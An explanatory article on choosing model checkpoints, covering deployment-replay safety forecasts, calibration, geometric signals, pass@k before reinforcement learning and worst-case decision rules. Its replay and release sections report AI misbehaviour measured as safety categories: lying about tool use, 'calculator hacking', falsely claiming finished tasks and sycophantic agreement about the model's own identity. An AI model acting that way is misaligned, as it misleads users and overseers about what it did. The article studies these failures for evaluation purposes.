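A company with an existing product can test candidates on messages its users wrote. Three OpenAI researchers published an early version of this idea in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in June 2026. They sampled user messages from recent conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies with a given problem to forecast how common it would be after release.

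This assumes that future users will write roughly what recent users wrote. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. Even a random sample of these conversations therefore represents only some of OpenAI's users.

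Williams and colleagues found that replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations predicted changes in ordinary use better than a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They tested whether each method correctly predicted that a problem would become more or less common from one model to the next. For problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

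The method did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. This matters less for choosing between checkpoints, because the simple forecast is the same for every candidate and so can't help a developer predict which will misbehave more. However, the study compared successive releases, and two checkpoints from the same run may differ much less.

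The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real product rather than from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. At least between models released a few months apart, reproducing the product accurately seems more important than having perfectly current conversations.

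Reproducing the product is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step may depend on files and services that have since changed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex. Another model imitated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. A judge shown a real and a simulated version side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because its customers use the agent differently.

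### Old public conversations as a substitute

Developers without a product, and outside auditors, can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this with WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that the Olmo 3 team also used. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, and compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

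The old conversations were still informative. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often they showed each kind of misbehaviour on WildChat, and again by their real rate. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. In the related tests by Williams and colleagues, results on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing a model this way is useful if nothing better is available, but it would often pick the wrong one.

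Williams and colleagues found that predictions of how common each problem would be were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few involve the long tasks that people now give to agents.

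### What past traffic cannot show

Even a perfect log covers only the people who already use the product. If a company launches in a new country, its existing logs will contain few of the new users' questions. They may also contain few questions from people who tried the old model, found it useless for their work and left. A better model might bring those people back, but the developer would have chosen it without testing it on the work they need done.

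New abilities cause a similar problem. People learn what a model can do and stop asking for things it does badly. If the next model can run a week-long project, the old logs will contain few such projects to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results should not be read as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in a model's abilities.

Replaying a single reply also misses how a conversation develops, since a more helpful first answer may lead the user to ask a more ambitious second question. In early tests, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, so the omission may not matter much for ordinary chat. It probably matters more for long tasks, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

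Replaying conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in about three of every 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of 100,000 conversations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI therefore recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks, and replay for problems likely to appear in ordinary use.

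Developers can also build targeted tests from past failures. In its account of safety work on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of one model after several incidents and turning the failures into new tests. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The company also argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content. But tests based on incidents are selected for difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often users will encounter a problem.

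### Putting together a collection of sets

No single set covers everything, so the developer should start by listing the deployments that are plausible enough to prepare for. Suppose a company has an English-language assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders, and the next version will also serve customers in Mexico and issue refunds. The company's list might include current customers, Spanish-speaking customers, ordinary refund requests and dishonest ones. Only current customers are well represented in the old logs, so the company has to get the other items from its business plans and past incidents.

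The company then builds a set for each item. Recent conversations are enough for current customers. For Mexico, the company could pay local people to write realistic requests and check the answers. Even a small set like this can be valuable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about benchmarks that test whether a model trained on photographs can recognise cartoons. They argue that anyone who really needed to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled ones. The refund tests need a simulated account system, so that the company can check what the assistant does as well as what it writes. The company should score each set separately, because current customers would dominate an average weighted by past traffic.

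Part of each set should stay sealed until the company has chosen a checkpoint. Dividing the data by source is better than shuffling all the examples together, because if the same person wrote both the validation requests and the sealed ones, a checkpoint that happens to suit that person's style will do well on both. The company could choose a checkpoint using requests from some writers and seal the requests from others. It could also seal the most recent month of traffic. It should limit how often anyone looks at the sealed scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding a little random noise to each reported score so that repeated looks reveal less about the data.

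The company should also write down what its held-out sets do not cover. They may include no voice messages, no customers who mix Spanish and English, and too little data to detect failures rarer than about one in 30,000 replies. If the company adds voice messages six months later, the team will know that it chose the current checkpoint without evidence about them. It can then collect some voice messages and test the current checkpoint on them, along with any other checkpoints it has kept.

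## Signals for ranking checkpoints and what each one misses

Once the held-out sets exist, the developer computes a selection signal, a number based on each checkpoint's behaviour on those sets, and ranks the checkpoints by it. The easiest signals to obtain use only data from the training source, while others also need unlabelled inputs from deployment. If the developer plans to train the chosen checkpoint further, the best signal may come from a trial run of that training.

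### Validation loss

The standard signal is validation loss, which measures how much probability a checkpoint gives to the right answers. For n validation examples with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, it is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Loss falls as a checkpoint gives right answers higher probabilities. It is useful for small models because it responds to small changes in those probabilities, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), language models that used up to a billion weights per token (a word or piece of a word) were close to chance accuracy on all but one downstream task. Their loss on the downstream tasks was noisy but loosely followed their validation loss.

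Loss and accuracy can also rank checkpoints differently. Suppose a test has ten questions with two possible answers each. Checkpoint A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.51. Checkpoint B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once, so it gets one question wrong, but its loss is only 0.10. A developer who only needs correct answers should prefer A, but ranking by loss would put B first.

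Loss is probably a weaker guide for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a student model learns to imitate a stronger model's next step, and the loss measures how well it predicts that step. In a full demonstration, every step starts from a situation the stronger model reached. When the student acts alone, one mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers. A low loss on demonstrations is little evidence that it can recover.

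Lower training loss may not bring better benchmark scores. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) compares several learning rates for training a 30-billion-parameter model on Cantonese text. The run with the best average benchmark score had the second-highest final training loss. This is only indirect evidence about validation loss.

A developer can try to predict task scores from losses. For each of 13 benchmarks, *K2-Horizon* (2026) fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from losses on ten validation sets and from the "answer loss", which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own answers to the benchmark's questions. The paper fitted these formulas on checkpoints of up to 7 billion parameters from earlier experiments, then used them to predict how three candidate data mixtures would perform in much longer runs. This takes less compute than training a full model on each mixture,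 but it assumes that the relation between loss and score stays the same as models grow, and it covers only skills that the 13 benchmarks test.

It is also not enough to show that a signal chooses better checkpoints than validation loss does because, as Chang and colleagues point out, this does not show that the chosen checkpoint is better than the last one.

### Accuracy first, then reliability

Two checkpoints that make the same mistake can differ in how confident they are about it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two checkpoints mistook a picture of a lampshade for flowers. The checkpoint with the best source accuracy gave "flowers" a probability of 95% and "lampshade" 1%. The other gave them 28% and 24%. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person would catch the second mistake but not the first.

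A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure calibration error, Liu and colleagues group predictions by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each group:

calibration error = Σ w_b (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²,

where w_b is the share of predictions in group b. A class-wise version makes the same comparison for the probability of each class.

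Calibration alone is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. On OfficeHome, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects, choosing the best-calibrated checkpoint meant choosing the one from step 0 in 94.4% of runs. That network hadn't yet learned the task, but it was well calibrated because its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The checkpoints chosen this way had an average accuracy of 2.55% on the new domain.

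Liu and colleagues therefore filter by accuracy first. Their method, accuracy-constrained reliability selection, works as follows:

1. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on held-out data from every training domain and average over the domains. Keep the checkpoints within 0.5 percentage points of the best.
2. Measure the loss and the class-wise calibration error of each remaining checkpoint. Rescale both measures so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1, using (m − min) / (max − min).
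3. Take the larger of each checkpoint's two rescaled errors, and choose the checkpoint for which it is smallest. Break ties by higher accuracy, then by earlier step.

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Loss | Calibration error | Rescaled loss | Rescaled calibration error | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
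| B | 89.8% | 0.34 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 89.6% | 0.30 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 88.9% | 0.28 | 2.5 | – | – | – |

D has the lowest loss and calibration error, but its accuracy is more than half a point below A's, so the first step eliminates it. The method selects B, which does fairly well on both measures.

The rescaling can exaggerate tiny differences, especially with few candidates. If only two checkpoints pass the filter and each is better on one measure, the larger of each checkpoint's two rescaled errors is 1, however close the checkpoints are. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, about four checkpoints per run passed the filter on average.

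The method was developed on PACS, then tested on 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Compared with choosing the checkpoint with the best source accuracy, it slightly reduced average calibration error on the new domain, from 2.77 to 2.48 on OfficeHome and from 9.10 to 8.90 on Terra Incognita (all multiplied by 100). Average accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.50, so the true effect may be zero.

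Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the method lost at least one point of accuracy on the new domain in 76 runs (14.1%), and about three points or more in the worst 5%. The half-point limit applies only to accuracy on the source data. Liu and colleagues couldn't show that combining the two measures was better than ranking the remaining checkpoints by either loss or class-wise calibration alone.

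Developers can often improve calibration without changing the checkpoint. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one constant, which changes the model's confidence but not its answers. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues fitted this constant on source data and lowered the average calibration error of the most accurate checkpoints from 5.58 to 5.00. Switching to checkpoints chosen for reliability lowered it only to 5.48, and adding temperature scaling to those checkpoints brought it to 4.99. Temperature scaling improved calibration in only five of the ten combinations of dataset and training method. Still, a developer who plans to use it has little reason to choose a checkpoint by calibration as well.

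### The geometry of a model's representations

Some signals are based on how a checkpoint arranges its inputs internally. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, just before its last layer. Pictures that the model treats as similar get nearby embeddings. A checkpoint that arranges the embeddings of each class in an orderly way might do better on unfamiliar pictures.

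Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, link two pictures of the same class if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. They compute two quantities from the resulting network of links. The first, which they call torsion, measures how tangled the network is. It is the sum of log λ over the non-zero eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records the links and their strengths. The second is curvature, which measures how much the neighbourhoods of linked pictures overlap. For linked pictures u and v it is

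κ(u, v) = 1 − W(u, v) / d(u, v),

where d is the distance between u and v, and W is the average distance needed to move u's neighbours onto v's neighbours. They standardise torsion and average curvature across the checkpoints of a run and subtract the second from the first. The checkpoint with the lowest result ranks first.

Hazratian and Zia tested these measures mainly on checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The rank correlation with OOD accuracy was −0.88 for torsion and +0.68 for curvature. But two simpler measures did at least as well. The correlation was −0.91 for the size of the embeddings and +0.93 for their anisotropy (how unevenly they spread over different directions).

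These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they cover checkpoints from all of training. Early checkpoints usually do badly everywhere and later ones do better, so any quantity that changes steadily during training, even the step number, will correlate with OOD accuracy. A developer needs a signal that can rank late checkpoints with nearly equal validation accuracy, which is much harder.

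When Hazratian and Zia shuffled the class labels, the correlations collapsed or reversed, but they largely survived when the embeddings were rotated, so the measures depend on how the classes are arranged. However, shuffling the labels would also make validation accuracy useless, so this check doesn't show that the geometric measures add anything to validation accuracy.

TopoGeoScore, from Hazratian and colleagues, adds measures of loops and gaps in the network of links. The score is a weighted sum of five features, with no negative weights. The method chooses the weights so that the score stays about the same under changes such as rotation or mild noise, and gets worse under changes such as shuffled labels. It needs no deployment data. But a score that detects shuffled labels won't necessarily predict accuracy in a new setting, and the mathematical guarantees cover the score's stability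 and how the method learns its weights.

Hazratian and colleagues report that their method's choices came close to the best available checkpoint in their main tests, which covered variants of CIFAR, corrupted ImageNet photographs, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and a network of scientific papers that changes over time. The ImageNet test compares different network designs rather than checkpoints from one run. The method requires examples sorted into classes, and a chat model's conversations aren't sorted that way.

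*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracks several geometric measures of language models during pretraining, including activation rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's outputs use. Even within a single layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have a high or a low rank, so a developer would not know which to prefer.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

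A developer with unlabelled deployment inputs can check how each checkpoint behaves on them. Hazratian and colleagues mention several ways to estimate accuracy from such inputs, including confidence thresholds and agreement between models.

**Thresholded confidence** estimates a checkpoint's accuracy in deployment as the share of deployment inputs on which its confidence is above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using labelled validation data, so that the share of validation examples with confidence below it equals the checkpoint's validation error. Suppose a checkpoint is 90% accurate on validation data, and 10% of its predictions there have confidence below 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7, and if 25% of its predictions on deployment inputs fall below that, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The developer sets a separate threshold for each checkpoint and picks the checkpoint with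 the highest estimate.

Estimating a checkpoint's accuracy from its confidence works if the checkpoint becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes, but fails when it is confidently wrong. A checkpoint that recognises camels by the sand may be 99% sure that a cow on a beach is a camel, so its estimated accuracy stays high while its real accuracy falls. A checkpoint that uses the animal's shape may be less sure about such an unusual picture, and the method could rank it lower even though it is right more often.

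**Agreement-on-the-line** uses pairs of models. The developer measures how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels, on both validation data and deployment inputs. On many datasets where ID and OOD accuracy fall on a straight line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks fall on nearly the same line. The developer can therefore find the line from agreement alone and use it to convert ID accuracy into an estimate of OOD accuracy:

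g(OOD accuracy) = a · g(ID accuracy) + b,

where a and b come from the agreement rates and g is the stretched scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy.

If a is positive, this simple version ranks checkpoints in the same order as ID accuracy, so it can't break ties between them. It is useful for predicting how far accuracy will drop. A more elaborate version estimates each model's accuracy from its agreement with all the others, which can change the order.

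Agreement is also misleading when models make the same mistakes. Two models that both rely on the background will agree that the cow on the beach is a camel. Checkpoints from the same run are especially likely to share mistakes because they share most of their training. A poor fit to the line is a useful warning that the developer can see without labels. But neither method can detect concept shift, where the right answers change.

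A developer who can label some of the logged questions can compare two checkpoints by labelling only those on which they disagree. Suppose they give different answers to 500 of 10,000 questions. On each of the other 9,500, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions can't affect which checkpoint is more accurate on the log. Labelling the 500 is therefore enough to rank the checkpoints on all 10,000, without any assumption about confidence or linear trends.

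### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

For a base checkpoint, one saved during pretraining, the unknown is how it will respond to the next stage of training.

Testing the candidates on the final tasks right away may be enough if the remaining training is short and similar to what came before. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes training at a constant learning rate, evaluating a few checkpoints on search and recommendation tasks, and then continuing from the best one with a learning rate that fell to zero.

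When the next stage is more different, current scores can give the wrong order. *No Second Run* (2026), by the organisations SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pretraining of a language model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The team scored 23 checkpoints before and after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They ranked 13 earlier and 10 later checkpoints separately because the earlier ones received twice as much fine-tuning. These four come from the earlier group:

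| Training step | Rank before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159,000 | 1 | 3 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 2 | tied for 4 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 195,000 | 5 | 2 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 6 | 1 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

The checkpoint at step 159,000 had the best base score, but the one at step 210,000 did best after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.796 among the earlier checkpoints and 0.438 among the later ones. Base scores were also a poor guide to when to stop training, because they stayed close to 61 from step 123,000 to step 210,000 while scores after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83.

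Steps 159,000 and 210,000 differ by only 0.61 points after fine-tuning, and the team fine-tuned each checkpoint with just one random seed, so the exact order is uncertain. The base and fine-tuned scores also come from different sets of benchmarks, which could explain some of the disagreement between them. The overall trend is clearer, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 between step number and fine-tuned score in both groups, calculated from the published scores. In this run, a later checkpoint was nearly always a better starting point for fine-tuning, even when its base score was lower.

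Tests that take less compute than fine-tuning may predict its result. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares three base models before and after identical fine-tuning for software tasks. After fine-tuning, the models solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the problems in a standard test. Three tests of the base models had ranked them in the same order. In one, their success rates within 32 attempts were 13.1%, 34.6% and 46.9%. This is encouraging, but a random ordering of three models is right one time in six, and these models differed much more in performance than neighbouring checkpoints usually do.

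One round of fine-tuning also misses how quickly a model improves with more data. The *No Second Run* team therefore fits a line to scores from several points during fine-tuning:

score(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀),

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain for each tenfold increase in data. Suppose model A starts at 50 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while model B starts at 46 and gains 8. They are level with ten times the initial data, and B leads by four points with a hundred times. A developer who stopped at the first measurement would have chosen A. The team has used this measure only to compare different models, and suggests applying it to checkpoints from one run in future work.

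### When reinforcement learning comes next

Even scores after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to results after reinforcement learning, as Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this with six versions of one partly pretrained checkpoint that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what the model had already seen. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. They then diverged widely under identical further training, both with reinforcement learning and with a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

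Averages can hide how varied a model's answers are. Suppose checkpoint X always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while checkpoint Y has a 50% chance of solving each question. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for a single question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. With ten attempts, X still solves 50% of the questions, but Y solves 99.9%.

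Y is the better starting point for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer each question g times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. For rewards of 0 or 1, Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the variance within a group as

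p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g.

With eight answers, this is 0.22 on every question for Y and zero on every question for X. X can't improve on the questions it fails because it never produces a right answer to reinforce.

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the data, then trained the resulting checkpoints with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. As fine-tuning increased, the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481. Checkpoints with a higher pass@1 before reinforcement learning tended to end up worse, so choosing the highest scorer could have meant starting from the worst checkpoint.

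Robot controllers show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), an earlier checkpoint had similar pass@1 to the final checkpoint but higher pass@k for large k, and it did better after reinforcement learning. This held for two training methods. But pass@k did not always rank much earlier checkpoints with lower pass@1 correctly, because the order depended on the task and on how much reinforcement learning followed. Pass@k is therefore a sensible way to compare checkpoints with similar pass@1, much as Liu and colleagues use reliability only among checkpoints with similar accuracy.

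The most direct approach is to run the next training stage on several candidates. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) applied thousands of steps of reinforcement learning to six models from different versions of the preceding stage, then picked the version with the best final accuracy, because scores before reinforcement learning had not identified the best starting point. For a large model, six full runs would be very expensive, and shorter trials could favour a candidate that improves quickly and then stalls.

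### Searching near a checkpoint's weights

A different idea is to measure how many better models lie close to a checkpoint. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add small random changes ε to a model's weights θ and define its solution density as the probability that the score s rises by at least m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

If 30 of 1,000 random changes raise accuracy by at least five points, the estimated density for that margin is 3%. Gan and Isola found that density rises with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A model with many improvements nearby may be easier to train further.

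Gan and Isola compared models of different sizes, so their results don't show that density can rank the checkpoints of one run. Density is also defined by improvement over each model's own score, so a weak checkpoint could have a high density because it has more room to improve. Some of the gains came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others, so a high density for mathematics is weak evidence of how the checkpoint will respond to training on a broad mixture.

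A checkpoint may also forget less in later training if it lies in a flat region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes training methods that favour such regions. A short phase of this training on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint reduced forgetting by 31% after later training on mathematics. This suggests that flatness could help in choosing a base checkpoint, but the experiments changed how the models were trained and did not test flatness for choosing among existing checkpoints.

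A base checkpoint that fine-tunes well on one dataset may do worse on others. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports fine-tuning checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations labelled with human preferences. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH data, but loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly as pretraining went on. A developer who tested only on the held-out data would have kept choosing later checkpoints without seeing that they had stopped improving on the other dataset.

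## Weighing average performance against the worst case

A developer who scores checkpoints on several held-out sets will usually find that no checkpoint leads on all of them. The developer then needs a rule for choosing a checkpoint from these scores, and every such rule implies an assumption about the deployment distribution, even if nobody has stated it.

The developer can drop any checkpoint that another one outscores on every test set. Choosing among the rest is harder. Here are three invented checkpoints, scored in percent on a familiar set (data like the training data), a shifted set (the same tasks from a new source) and a rare-use set (requests that few current users make).

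| Checkpoint | Familiar | Shifted | Rare use | Plain average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 84 | 50 | 76.0 | 50 | 16 |
| B | 88 | 80 | 58 | 75.3 | 58 | 8 |
| C | 76 | 72 | 66 | 71.3 | 66 | 18 |

### Four decision rules

Let sⱼ(c) be the score of checkpoint c on set j.

The **weighted average** rule gives each set a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and selects the checkpoint with the highest Σ wⱼ sⱼ(c). With equal weights, it selects A, which also scores highest on the familiar set alone. This rule suits a developer who knows roughly how much each kind of use will matter.

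The **worst-set rule** picks the checkpoint whose lowest score is highest. Here it picks C, whose lowest score is 66. The rule suits a developer who has no idea of the deployment mix and wants a guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explains why the rule provides one. Accuracy on any mixture of the sets is a weighted average of the accuracies on each set, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when all the traffic is of that kind. C is therefore at least 66% accurate on every mixture of these three sets, while A could fall to 50%.

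**Minimax regret** compares each checkpoint with the best one available. Regret on a set is the gap to the top score there:

rⱼ(c) = maxₖ sⱼ(k) − sⱼ(c),

where k runs over all the candidates. The rule picks the checkpoint whose largest regret is smallest. A gives up nothing on the first two sets but 16 points on rare use, and C gives up 18 on the familiar set. B gives up 6, 4 and 8, so the rule picks B. A developer who uses it is also unsure of the mix, but wants to avoid having passed over a much better checkpoint.

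With **minimum thresholds followed by ranking**, the developer rejects any checkpoint below a set level and ranks the rest, for example by average. If the threshold on rare use is 50, all three checkpoints pass and A wins. At 55, A is eliminated and B wins, and at 60, only C passes. The rule makes sense if the product is unusable below some level and the developer can justify setting that level at 55 rather than 50.

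### The bet inside an average

Suppose the rare-use set has weight w and the other two sets share the rest equally. The weighted averages are then

A: 89 − 39w  B: 84 − 26w  C: 74 − 8w.

A is best when w is below 5/13 (about 0.38), B is best between 5/13 and 5/9 (about 0.56), and C is best above that. A developer who reports only the plain average is in effect assuming that w is one third, which is close to the point where B becomes better than A.

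The weight w can reflect how serious mistakes are as well as how much traffic each use receives. If rare uses make up 10% of requests and all mistakes are equally serious, w is 0.1 and A is clearly better. If a mistake on a rare use is ten times as serious, w becomes 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and B is better. Two people who agree on the traffic forecast could therefore still prefer different checkpoints because they disagree about how serious mistakes on rare uses are.

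*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for choosing language models in high-stakes fields, has developers write these weights down. Its score adds up weighted quality measures and subtracts weighted penalties for cost and delay. Reviewers can then challenge the priorities directly and recalculate the choice with different weights.

A developer who can't settle on weights can test how much the choice of checkpoint depends on them. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) used up to 10,000 random weightings of its metrics to test how many models to combine for classifying cervical cells, and the two-model combination was the most stable choice. If all possible weightings of the three sets above are equally likely, A wins in 62% of cases, B in 18% and C in 20%. These figures would be a useful warning to publish alongside a choice of A. But treating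 all weightings as equally likely is also an assumption about deployment, and it may be a poor one if one of the sets covers uses that are rare in deployment.

Some compromise checkpoints don't have the best weighted average under any choice of weights. Suppose B had scored 82, 74 and 57. The midpoint between A and C is 85, 78 and 58, which is higher on every set, so for any weights at least one of A and C has a better average than B. Minimax regret would still pick B, whose largest regret is 12. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case in training, where no weighting of the data leads to the model with the best worst-case loss. A developer who wants this kind of compromise has to use a rule other than a weighted average.

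### Thresholds in practice

Developers seem to like thresholds because some failures are hard to weigh against a few points of average quality. *MERCI Cards* suggests thresholds for cost and delay when a team has a fixed budget. In practice, though, every candidate checkpoint may fail to meet the thresholds.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes this problem in the release of a small Tamil language model. Before their pilot runs, the developers required a checkpoint to stay within 1.0 of an earlier checkpoint's translation score, at least match its tool-use score, and pass every test item on the model's identity and on users in crisis. They planned to choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score. No checkpoint was eligible. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed only one item, in which they agreed with a user who falsely claimed that the model had earlier called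 itself Gemma, a different model. The developers waived that item, made step 700 their finalist, and reported that the released model still has the flaw.

The waiver was probably reasonable, since the failure looks minor next to mishandling a crisis. But a threshold is closer to a preference if the developers can drop it after seeing the results. They could partly avoid this by deciding in advance which thresholds are absolute and what to do if no checkpoint passes, such as training for longer or keeping the old model.

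Developers may also choose a checkpoint because it meets set thresholds, even when another has better scores elsewhere. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. The developers released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. They warn that anyone who repeats their published comparison will choose step 2,200 instead.

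The size of the accuracy margin also matters. When Liu and colleagues kept only the image classifier checkpoints within 0.1 points of the best source accuracy, an average of 1.3 checkpoints per run remained, so the second stage had almost nothing to choose from. A margin of one point left an average of 9.7. No single margin was best on all their datasets.

A loose threshold may be enough to remove the worst candidates. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) tested a rule for systems that detect faulty machines by sound. The rule rejects the bottom tenth of candidates and ranks the rest by a separate criterion. It gained 5.2 and 2.3 points over choosing by the usual development score with two audio networks, and lost 1.2 points with a third, where the development score happened to pick the best candidate. A sensible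 fixed default did about as well on two of the three networks, so the evidence for the full rule is modest.

### How much worst-group selection helps

Most experiments on the worst-set rule divide one dataset into groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether a person is blond, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so a model can do very well on average while misclassifying most of them.

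Sagawa and colleagues compared plain training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the model to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group. They used worst-group validation accuracy to choose when to stop training with each method.

| Dataset | Plain training: average | Plain training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
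| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Both methods used the same selection rule, so the difference between them comes from training. Developers can't select a robust checkpoint if training never produced one. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, which many developers would accept in exchange for gains of 11 to 41 points on the worst group.

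Later work held the training method fixed and changed the selection rule. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) studied three methods meant to improve accuracy on weak groups without using group labels in training. Their own method, JTT, trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy after they tuned it on validation data for either average or worst-group accuracy.

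| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Changing the rule improved results by 14 to 53 points. All three methods train without group labels but depend heavily on them in the validation set.

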